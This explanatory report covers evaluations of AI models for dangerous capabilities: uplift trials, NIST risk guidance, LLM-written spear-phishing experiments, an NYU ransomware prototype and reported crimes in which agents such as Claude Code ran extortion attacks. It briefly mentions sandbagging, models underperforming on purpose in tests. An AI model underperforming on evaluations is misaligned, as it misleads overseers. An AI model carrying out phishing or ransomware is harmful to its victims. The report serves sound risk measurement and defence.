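# Evaluating language agents on phishing, ransomware, vulnerability exploitation and weapon design

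## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and academics run their own. Much of the published work covers phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), the exploitation of software flaws, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

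The models are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. Evaluators increasingly test them as language agents, which are language models that have tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop so that they can carry out many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next one, until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget.

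Tests of such agents for dangerous abilities date from early 2023, when ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team tested whether an agent built on either model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and adapt to obstacles. Its report that summer described four simple agents and twelve tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, distinguished evaluations of what a model can do from evaluations of what it tends to do, and argued that both should inform decisions about training and release. In 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested the Gemini 1.0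 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and an agent's ability to reason about itself. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

### Capability, uplift and risk

What a model can do alone is different from how much it adds to what a person can do and from how much harm is likely to follow, though the three are easily confused. If an agent breaks into a practice server unaided in 40 of 100 attempts, that result measures a capability of the model and the software around it. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than with the tools they already have. Either can be high while the other is low. A model may answer expert questions but give a beginner little uplift because the beginner would never think to ask them. A model that fails a long task on its own may still get a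 beginner past the one step where beginners give up.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Measured uplift can be zero, or negative if the model wastes people's time.

Risk brings in everything outside the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, has drafted voluntary guidance for developers on this subject. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude, and traces it partly to attackers' motives and resources and to society's defences. A crude formula shows how these enter:

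expected harm = number of people who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

The uplift that a trial would measure can stay the same while the number of successful crimes changes. Suppose 20 people a year attempt some crime, and a trial would find that a model raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%. The expected number of successes then rises from two a year to three. If the model also leads another 20 people to try, the number rises to six. If defenders then learn to stop nine in ten of the attempts that would have worked, it falls to 0.6, below the original two.

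### Threat models, bottlenecks and the baseline

A threat model describes who would cause a harm, how, and with what resources. NIST calls it a threat profile and asks developers to write down the actor, the sequence of tasks that leads to the harm, the AI model's relevance to each task, and the resulting harm. One capability can belong to several threat models, since a criminal gang and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws quite differently.

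A model usually helps with only some steps in the chain, so it matters whether it helps with the bottleneck, the step that most often stops people from succeeding. If a person succeeds at three independent steps 90%, 80% and 5% of the time, the whole plan works 3.6% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises that to 4%, whereas one that raises the last step from 5% to 10% doubles it to 7.2%. An evaluation of the first step could therefore report near-perfect performance while measuring almost none of the danger. For many serious harms, NIST points out, the hard steps involve physical infrastructure, distribution or other real-world complications, and controls on materials may affect the outcome more than any software does.

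The comparison has to be with the internet and existing tools because a would-be attacker already has them. If the unaided participants in a trial had no web access, the model's measured effect would include help that a search engine could have given. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline at open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. NIST's list of alternatives also includes existing AI models, which makes sense but can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of five successive models raises success by a fifth over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but success with the fifth model is about 2.5 times what it was at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed group that has no AI shows the total increase. The problem is worst with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer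 cannot undo the release and the model stays in the baseline permanently.

### Kinds of evidence

Question sets are the easiest evidence to gather. Evaluators give a model a fixed list of questions and score the answers against a key, or ask specialists to grade them. Google, for instance, had experts judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about CBRN. The method is quick and repeatable, so it is good for tracking change between models. But it measures knowledge under exam conditions, and a right answer doesn't show whether a person could act on it. Scores can also be too high, because test questions may have leaked into the training data, or too low, because the model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

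In an automated agent task, the agent gets a computer and a goal, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. Security tests often hide a string of text that the agent can retrieve only by exploiting a planted flaw. Harder versions use real software and may count any zero-day (a flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it) that the agent finds. Completing a task is strong evidence that the agent can do it, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent might have succeeded with a better set-up. Designers favour goals that a program can check, so these tests mostly leave out work that depends on other people's reactions or on laboratory skill.

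A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. To succeed in one, an agent must carry out a long sequence of actions, move between machines and recover from mistakes. A test with a single planted flaw doesn't measure these abilities. How well success in a range predicts success against a real company depends on what the designers left out, especially staff who notice and respond to intrusions.

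Only human trials measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or to join a control group, which usually has ordinary internet access but not the model. Because assignment is random, the model probably caused any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing advanced models. However, the trials can take months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time they finish. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs the same skills. The results apply to weapon building only to the extent that the two tasks are similar. Volunteers may also differ from criminals in patience, motive and willingness to spend money.

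Records of observed misuse come from developers' monitoring, the police and security firms, and they involve real attackers and victims. But there is no control group, so nobody knows what the same criminals would have managed without the model. The records also cover only the cases that somebody noticed, so a count of them is a minimum and can't be used to work out a rate.

The set-up affects all tests in which evaluators run the model themselves. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and too little of it makes the model look safer than it is. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that stop a released model from giving harmful help. In safeguards-off testing, evaluators disable some or all of these to measure the underlying capability. The results indicate what someone who stole the model or evaded its safeguards could obtain,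 but are less informative about what an ordinary user could. Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt.

### Uplift in numbers

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed in the control group. There are two common ways to compare them:

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

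risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people attempt a stand-in task with a model and 100 attempt it with only the internet. Fifteen succeed with the model and ten without it. The absolute uplift is 5 percentage points, or five more successes per 100 people, and the risk ratio is 1.5, or a 50% increase. Both figures are accurate, but the ratio doesn't show the starting rate, since a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% also gives 1.5. Estimating the number of additional successful attacks requires the absolute uplift and a rough estimate of how many people will try.

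With groups this small, luck could account for the whole gap. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 3.2 for the ratio and from about −4 to +14 percentage points for the difference. The model might hinder people slightly or triple their success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15% (a power of 80%) at the conventional 5% significance level, a trial would need nearly 700 people in each group. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore often weak evidence that there is no effect.

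### The argument for measuring harmful capability uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm should become a core safety measure, and that evaluators rarely measure it. They note that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general ability, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Human graders judge a model's output without trying to use it. Red-teamers, who try to draw harmful output from a model, generally stop once they get it, and they seldom report what they could have found with a web search.

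Their review of public evaluations supports the complaint. Of the nine entries they tabulate, four give no sample size and only one has available data. The published ratios of aided to unaided performance range from 0.94 to 2.5. The largest stated sample is 100 people, 25 per condition. Many of these studies graded plans or answers on a scale, which yields more information per participant than pass or fail, so the figure of 700 does not apply directly to them. Still, some had only eight or ten people per group.

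The remedy they propose is a trial with three conditions: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is the harmful capability uplift ratio,

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

which for success rates is just the risk ratio. The model-alone condition is the less familiar part of the design, and with agents it may be the most useful. Suppose that in the invented trial the model alone succeeds in 40 attempts out of 100. People with the model, at 15, are then getting in its way, and a trial without that condition would badly understate what someone could achieve by handing over the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues capture this with a second ratio, which divides the joint performance by the better of the two separate ones. Here it is 15/40, or about 0.38.

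U has weaknesses as a headline number. It becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, which the paper treats as a "novel-capability flag" deserving the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If a quarter of unaided people can do a task, a control group of ten will have no successes about one time in eighteen. The paper also recommends the ratio for comparing studies that use different measures, including subjective quality scores. That seems optimistic, because the ratio depends on where a scale starts. A rise from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale gives 1.25, but on a scale that starts one point lower, the same improvement is a rise from 3 to 4, which gives 1.33.

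The paper argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so it reverses the usual statistical priorities of behavioural science. It recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as U of 5 or more, and recruiting enough people to detect it with 95% power. The number needed depends heavily on how often people succeed unaided, as these approximate calculations for a pass-or-fail task show.

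| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 690 | 1,130 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 285 | 470 |

A fivefold effect is easy to detect when the task is moderately hard, but difficult to detect when almost nobody can do the task, as is presumably true of the tasks that lead to the gravest harms. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of 5. The invented trial was inconclusive, but its upper limit of 3.2 would count as evidence against a fivefold effect. The paper recommends this kind of reasoning, called equivalence testing, in which researchers who want to claim safety should show that the effect falls inside limits they fixed beforehand. Whether a threefold increase would be tolerable is a question about risk that can't be settled by a ratio alone.

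The hardest problem is finding a valid stand-in task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring every task on features such as complexity, required expertise, materials and reversibility (their example uses 18 scores), and then calculating how similar the stand-in is to the task of concern. Researchers would trust a stand-in only after checking that uplift on it predicts uplift on similar tasks. But the validation protocol also requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody may do when the target is a weapon. In practice, researchers could run the checks only on tasks somewhat different from the real one. The paper is also inconsistent about how strong the prediction must be. Its main text suggests that a stand-in should explain at least 25% of the variation in the other task, while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%.

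Large trials cannot keep up with new models, so the paper also proposes forecasting uplift from benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. Learning how benchmark scores relate to uplift requires many good trials, and the nine so far are uneven and provide only a limited basis.

### Marginal risk in the NIST guidance

NIST starts from the threat and treats a model's performance as one input among several. Its second public draft, from 2025, concerns marginal risk, the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces. Before training, a developer lists threat profiles and estimates the likelihood and impact of harm from each, relative to what attackers could already do with existing models and other digital tools. The estimate accounts for how many malicious actors there may be, what they want, what physical barriers they face and how well prepared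 society is. It also covers changes that a success rate would not measure, such as a model making an attack cheaper or letting one person mount it more often.

The next step is measurement, which NIST suggests starting with inexpensive automated tests that can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. More costly and precise tests follow if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. NIST warns that more rigorous and realistic tests may not confirm a danger suggested by a cheap benchmark. Teams that test the safeguards should work with the model both with and without them, and should have either resources comparable to a real attacker's or an easier task to compensate. The developer then judges what risk remains with safeguards in place and leaves a margin of safety, which is wider when the harm is more serious or the estimate is less certain.

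NIST's rule is that a stand-in task in these exercises should be at least as easy as the real harm, counting any difficulty that safeguards add. If a capable team fails at the easier task, that is reassuring, but its success is only weak evidence that it could cause the real harm. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT instead want a stand-in on which both success and failure predict the real outcome, which would be more informative but much harder to validate.

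Official guidance is still being developed. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about automated tests of language models and agents. On 24 November 2026, it released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

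## Phishing: experiments that count who clicks

Researchers can study phishing under conditions very close to the real crime. They write a deceptive email with a harmless link, send it to volunteers and count the clicks. Most recent experiments concern spear phishing, in which the attacker uses public information about one person to tailor a message to them. Tailoring used to take a skilled person's time, and the worry is that a language agent can do it for a few cents.

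### The 2024 experiment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or charity donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. The team then randomly assigned each volunteer to receive one of four kinds of email.

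The generic group got a message adapted from real spam. The "human expert" group got one the researchers wrote using published principles of persuasion. For the automated group, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email that went out unedited. The last group's emails came from the same system, but the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the emails went out. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, usually by no more than a few words.

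| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Automated model | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Model with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The agent's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Newer models have long since replaced the two used in the experiment, so the results are out of date. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports on the same 101 people and defends the method more fully.

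### Why there are two comparison groups

The automated emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the generic ones, which stand in for bulk spam that costs a criminal almost nothing to send. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 65 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But the emails differed in more than tailoring. The generic one advertised a paid workshop, while the expert one offered work on a research project. The generic message printed in the paper also gives a start date in February 2024, whereas the expert message has a November 2024 deadline. If the team sent both that autumn, the generic group was invited to a workshop that had already happened.

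The expert group is relevant to a different question, whether a model can replace a skilled phisher. The paper concludes that the automated emails performed on par with those written by human experts. But with about 25 people per group, the true difference could be nearly 30 points in either direction. Showing that the two perform equally well would require many more people and the kind of equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

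A formatting mistake also affected the expert group. In 11 of its 24 emails, the link covered far more text than intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct version. The researchers correctly say that the effect isn't statistically significant, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' click rate would have been below 54% without it.

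In an earlier experiment with 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), generic emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients, emails written by GPT from 30–44%, and emails written by the expert method from 69–79%. Much of the model's new parity with the experts in 2024 comes from a fall of at least 15 points in the experts' rate, though the model's rate also rose. Heiding and colleagues present the 2024 result as a sharp improvement in the models. The two experiments are hard to compare because they used different samples and messages.

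Neither comparison measures uplift directly, because the participants were targets and nobody randomly assigned would-be phishers to work with or without a model. A beginner who would otherwise send spam might gain most of the 42 points, while an expert might gain no extra clicks but would save a lot of time.

### The cost estimate

Researching a target and writing an email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, though they timed this on only four targets. The automated system cost about four cents per email in model fees. To estimate what this means for a criminal, Heiding and colleagues calculate

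revenue per email = chance of a click × chance that a click pays × payoff

They set the payoff at $136 and the chance that a click pays at 2.35% in their middle case. Automated and expert emails each bring in about $1.70. They allow one minute of human time for an automated email and 30 for an expert one, so at US wages automated phishing pays about $66 an hour more than an ordinary job, and expert phishing $31 an hour less. An attacker in a low-wage country who spent $16,120 building the tool would recover the money after roughly 10,000 targets.

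The calculation assumes that the expert spends half an hour on every email, but in the experiment all 24 people received the same message. Divided among them, half an hour is little more than a minute each, and most of automation's advantage disappears. The authors accept that a shared message can work for a small group of similar people, but argue that it would fail with a large and varied one. That is plausible, and automated tailoring would matter most for such a group, but they didn't test the claim.

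### Older volunteers and a larger trial

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test phishing emails on older people. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. The 108 volunteers, from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, each received one to three of these emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked.

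There was no control group, so the 11% doesn't measure what the chatbots added. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* cites the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients send test scams to their own employees. In 2024, 5.8% of millions of these emails succeeded. The equivalent per-email rate for the older volunteers was 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). The people and messages were too different for a close comparison, but the chatbots' emails don't look exceptionally effective.

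Heiding and Lermen suspect that their result is too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. Reuters points out that hand-picking the most persuasive messages may have raised it. Both could be true, and the study can't show which mattered more. It also can't rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks and ChatGPT's drew none, but there were only 33 ChatGPT emails, so their true click rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

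Google said it had added safeguards after learning from Reuters that Gemini had written a phishing email for a reporter. Gemini was not part of the volunteer test.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. The system searched the web using each person's email address and generated a tailored message for about three cents. Tailored emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a language model had written the generic version. This comparison, which the 2024 experiment lacked, suggests that the model's advantage comes more from cheap research on the target than from fluent writing.

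### From a click to a loss

For a scam to succeed, a victim who clicks must still hand over a password or money, and other defences may still stop the attack. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician, told Reuters that he had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but that his bank had blocked the charge.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a loss, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because people who fall for one deception may fall for the next, or lower, because some will notice the trick after clicking. They say AI phishing is more profitable than manual phishing at every rate in that range. This assumes that a click is worth the same however the email was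 written, which none of these experiments measured. The team says it wants to study what happens after the click.

A reader of the team's online summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, commented that if the profits are so large, criminals should already be doing this everywhere. The reply was that it was just a matter of time.

Spam filters also complicate the result. The researchers sent their emails in a way meant to avoid filters, and they reworded or dropped generic messages that mail providers blocked. In the 2026 version, they explain that they wanted to measure people's reactions, not the performance of filters. They add that no provider exempted their emails and that filters blocked none of the AI-written ones. Much ordinary spam never reaches an inbox, so leaving out blocked messages probably makes the generic emails look more effective than they are, and the real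 gap could be wider. But about 50 AI-written emails can't show whether filters would let through thousands from the same attacker.

The volunteers may also be easier targets than most people. They had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which the authors say made them easy to find online, and they were expecting "targeted marketing emails" from the study. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, and the authors suggest that the true click rates could be higher if the others never checked their email. They define activity as claiming the gift card or clicking, so all 44 people who clicked count as active, while someone who read the email, ignored it and never claimed the gift card does not. Workplace studies come closer to ordinary conditions. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes one that covered roughly 9,000 employees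 of a large public university over 11 months.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers have ethical reasons to end the experiment at the click. Going further would mean inviting people to type real passwords into a fake page. Even testing with a harmless link requires deception, because people who know they are in a phishing test will look for the trick.

An institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, approved both Heiding experiments. In the 2024 study, volunteers agreed beforehand to receive emails based on the information they had given. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that the system would record clicks, and the board agreed that withholding this was necessary. Every link led only to a survey page about the study. Because the volunteers' consent had been incomplete, the team debriefed them afterwards,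 explaining what it had tracked, how their public information exposed them to attack, and how they could protect themselves. The researchers say that nobody complained and that several people thanked them.

The older volunteers who clicked went straight to a page explaining that the email was part of a study. Telling people immediately spares them worry, but it may distort later measurements. Someone who has clicked once will recognise the next message, and members of the same club talk to each other.

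To protect the participants' data, only researchers at the institution whose board approved the 2024 study handled identifiable information, and the paper does not name that institution or the volunteers' affiliations. The team also withheld its main prompt and source code. Czybik and colleagues offer their code only to official security institutions and academic collaborators, after ethical review and under confidentiality agreements. These measures do less to protect third parties. The 2024 agent looked for a target's collaborators and acquaintances, who had not agreed to take part. The people whom agents contacted without being asked to in the 2026 incidents had not agreed to take part either.

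Researchers can avoid deception by showing people the emails openly. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took this approach because the researchers judged that testing messages on their intended targets raised substantial ethical concerns. One group of participants rated three AI-written spear-phishing emails, another rated three real ones from an industry database, and both also saw two harmless emails. This shows which messages look suspicious to someone who is paying attention, but people often clear their inboxes without paying attention.

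### Scoring the help a criminal would get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a method that needs no targets. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote two requests for each stage. Some versions of the requests stated the criminal purpose and others hid it. They sent the requests to 14 models and collected 20,088 responses.

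GPT-4.1 graded every response on two six-point scales. The actionability scale runs from a refusal (1) through materials ready for immediate use (4) to a tool that needs almost no human direction (6). The information scale measures how far a response goes beyond what a basic web search would provide. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that current risks from text-generating models are relatively minimal.

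The AISI scores cover the whole crime, so they could be consistent with a 54% click rate if models give poor help with most stages but excellent help with the opening message. If criminals mainly lack the time to write to thousands of people individually, good help at that one stage could increase fraud considerably.

The low scores also reflect both refusals and inability. Among models whose safeguards developers had removed, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more on actionability. The test included only two such models, both small, so it gives little idea of what a leading model could do without safeguards.

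The framework also does not measure uplift. For the information scale, experts judged from experience what a web search would turn up, without running any searches, and Mai and colleagues list this as a limitation. Evaluators can repeat the test on each new model without deceiving anyone. They will need to, because the newest models in the study date from 2025, and among the models that reason at length before answering, responses that used more reasoning gave more help.

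## Ransomware: a research prototype and observed crime

Many ransomware gangs copy a victim's files before locking them, then threaten to publish the copies. Some skip the locking and rely on the threat alone. Researchers can send volunteers a harmless phishing link, but they can't lock volunteers' files to see who pays, so the evidence on AI and ransomware comes from simulated machines and records of real crimes.

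### The New York University prototype

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University (NYU) asked whether a language model could carry out an attack on a computer without human direction, from surveying the files to writing the ransom note. They also examined how well it would choose what to attack and what traces it would leave for defenders. They tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Commercial providers block requests of this kind, but a criminal could download the open models, as the researchers did.

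The researchers simulated a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller of the kind that runs industrial equipment. Each machine held ordinary files and ten sensitive ones, and each model ran ten times on each kind of machine. They scored each stage separately. The table gives the two most informative scores, with the smaller model's first.

| Simulated machine | Sensitive files found | Chosen files successfully attacked |
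|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% / 83% | 86% / 91% |
| Company server | 72% / 78% | 90% / 98% |
| Embedded controller | 38% / 48% | 93% / 100% |

Both models nearly always chose the action the researchers thought suited each machine: stealing files from the personal computer, encrypting them on the server and destroying them on the controller. Theft worked in 65% of runs, encryption in 85% and destruction in 95%. The team estimated that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, a commercial model it didn't test.

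The score for finding sensitive files is the share of the ten sensitive files that the model flagged, so a model that flagged every file on the machine would score 100%. According to the paper, a run passes this stage only if the model finds all ten. But the paper reports a 100% pass rate for the larger model on the controller, where that model found 48% of the files on average, so the pass rates must use a looser standard.

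The count of successful encryption runs is also generous, because it includes runs with incorrect code. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of its eight successful runs. Most of the errors were minor, though Raz and colleagues acknowledge that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. If a gang can't restore one victim's files, later victims have little reason to pay.

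The larger model refused between 68% and 86% of requests to open the sensitive files, depending on the machine, while the smaller one refused nothing. The refusals made the ransom notes less personal but didn't stop the attacks.

The team reports that the attack showed few of the usual signs of ransomware, such as heavy disk activity. This is based on one monitored run, in which the program encrypted nine files. The researchers had told the model to attack only sensitive files, and they report no run of conventional ransomware for comparison. They recommend that defenders monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoys and control which programs can contact language models.

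### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a Google site that checks uploaded files against many antivirus products and that security firms search for new threats. ESET said from the start that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the firm knew nothing about the program's origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

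PromptLock was the NYU prototype. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it during final testing. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned this two days after its announcement, though the firm's correction is dated 3 September. In it, ESET maintains that the samples are "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware", which is true only if a laboratory program that nobody used in a crime counts as a case. The entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) incident monitor, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), is more cautious and notes that the program had caused no actual harm.

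According to the NYU paper, the team released no usable ransomware samples, but ESET's announcement lists seven samples from VirusTotal. Both may be true, because NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program won't function outside a laboratory. That limits the harm the upload could have done, but makes the prototype weaker evidence about real attacks.

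Uploading a file to VirusTotal in effect publishes it to the security industry. The team could have tested the program against antivirus products on isolated machines, or warned the main security firms and named someone at the university who could confirm its origin. A label inside the file would have helped, but a criminal could copy it, so firms would still need to check with a person.

Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people discussing defences. Raz also told CyberScoop that coverage spread widely because reports mistakenly presented the program as being in the wild. Such mistakes waste investigators' time and make it easier to dismiss the next warning. The team was more careful with its other materials, withholding scripts and records that it feared attackers could use.

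### Why the prototype doesn't measure uplift

In the experiment, open-weight models from 2025 could complete these stages on a prepared machine. Nobody attempted the same job with existing criminal tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better a criminal would do with the models.

Those tools are plentiful. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the European Union police agency's annual assessment of cybercrime, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Many gangs sell ransomware as a service, leasing the software to "affiliates" who carry out the attacks and pay a subscription or a share of the proceeds. Someone who can't program could already obtain working ransomware this way. A fair test of uplift would compare affiliates using a rented kit with affiliates using the prototype, and the prototype might well do worse.

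Writing the code may not be the bottleneck either. Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker was already inside the machine. They left out spreading through a network, evading security software, negotiating with the victim and collecting the money. Other researchers test agents on simulated networks, which covers some of the missing steps. But if most would-be extortionists fail at breaking in or getting paid, having an agent write the code would add few successful crimes.

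The paper's best argument for concern is economic. It cites average payouts of more than $2 million in 2025 and says that gangs prefer large victims. If software replaced the gangs' skilled staff, small victims could become worth attacking, and the number of attacks could rise even if each were no more likely to succeed. This is plausible, but the team didn't measure how much of a gang's labour goes into the stages it automated.

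### Crimes that Anthropic reported in 2025

In the same month, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described criminals who had used its Claude models. One was a UK-based seller who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the other difficult parts without Claude.

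If that is right, the model gave the seller a great deal of uplift, and the seller could sell the resulting software to many buyers. But those buyers could have gone to other suppliers, so the model may have had much less effect on the number of attacks than on what the seller could do. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought the software or whether anyone used it on a victim.

The other major case involved extortion without encryption. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one operator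 with AI could have the impact of a criminal team, but gave no figure for ransoms paid.

In both cases the company banned the accounts and developed new ways to detect similar activity.

### Evidence from 2026

The most detailed evidence from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes several operators Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment to keep it private. One breach went from first access to mass theft within hours. In another, the attacker used one stolen login token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of that affiliate's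 work.

Anthropic also reports that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. Anthropic argues that AI mainly cuts the labour and skill that each attack needs, which makes less valuable targets worth pursuing. This is close to the NYU team's economic argument, but Anthropic's cases involved real victims.

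On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack it named JadePuffer as the first that an AI agent had run from start to finish. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported that the agent, without a human operating it, broke in, stole credentials, encrypted 1,342 configuration items in a company's database and left a ransom note.

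Later reports qualified this. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the agent didn't accomplish every step, and Silicon Canals, a technology news site, says that a person chose the target, set up the infrastructure and supplied credentials. The attack was also badly flawed as a way of making money, because the agent never saved the decryption key and the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes an analyst at the security firm Expel who thought the operator looked unskilled. But an unskilled person who gets this far may have received considerable uplift, and the victim still lost the data.

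In November 2026, the security firm Bitdefender reported an attack by the 3AM ransomware group on European schools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes the attack as carried out partly by people and partly by an AI agent, and as the first such case the firm had investigated.

Police evidence is more general. Europol reports that ransomware services are adding AI features to attract affiliates, but it still describes agentic AI as a "developing driver" of crime. Its assessment mainly covers 2025, so it doesn't contradict the later cases.

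CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Of the ransomware victims among them, 84% said that attackers had used AI. This is poor evidence of how often AI agents carry out ransomware attacks, because victims can rarely see which tools an attacker used, and "used AI" could mean anything from polishing an email to running the whole attack.

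### What incident reports add to tests

Real cases can show that a test measures the wrong thing. The NYU prototype scored highly for encrypting and destroying files on a single machine, while the largest extortion cases that Anthropic described relied on stealing data from many systems. An evaluation that covered only ransomware code would have missed those cases. JadePuffer reveals a different flaw, because a test that only counted encrypted files would have scored it a success.

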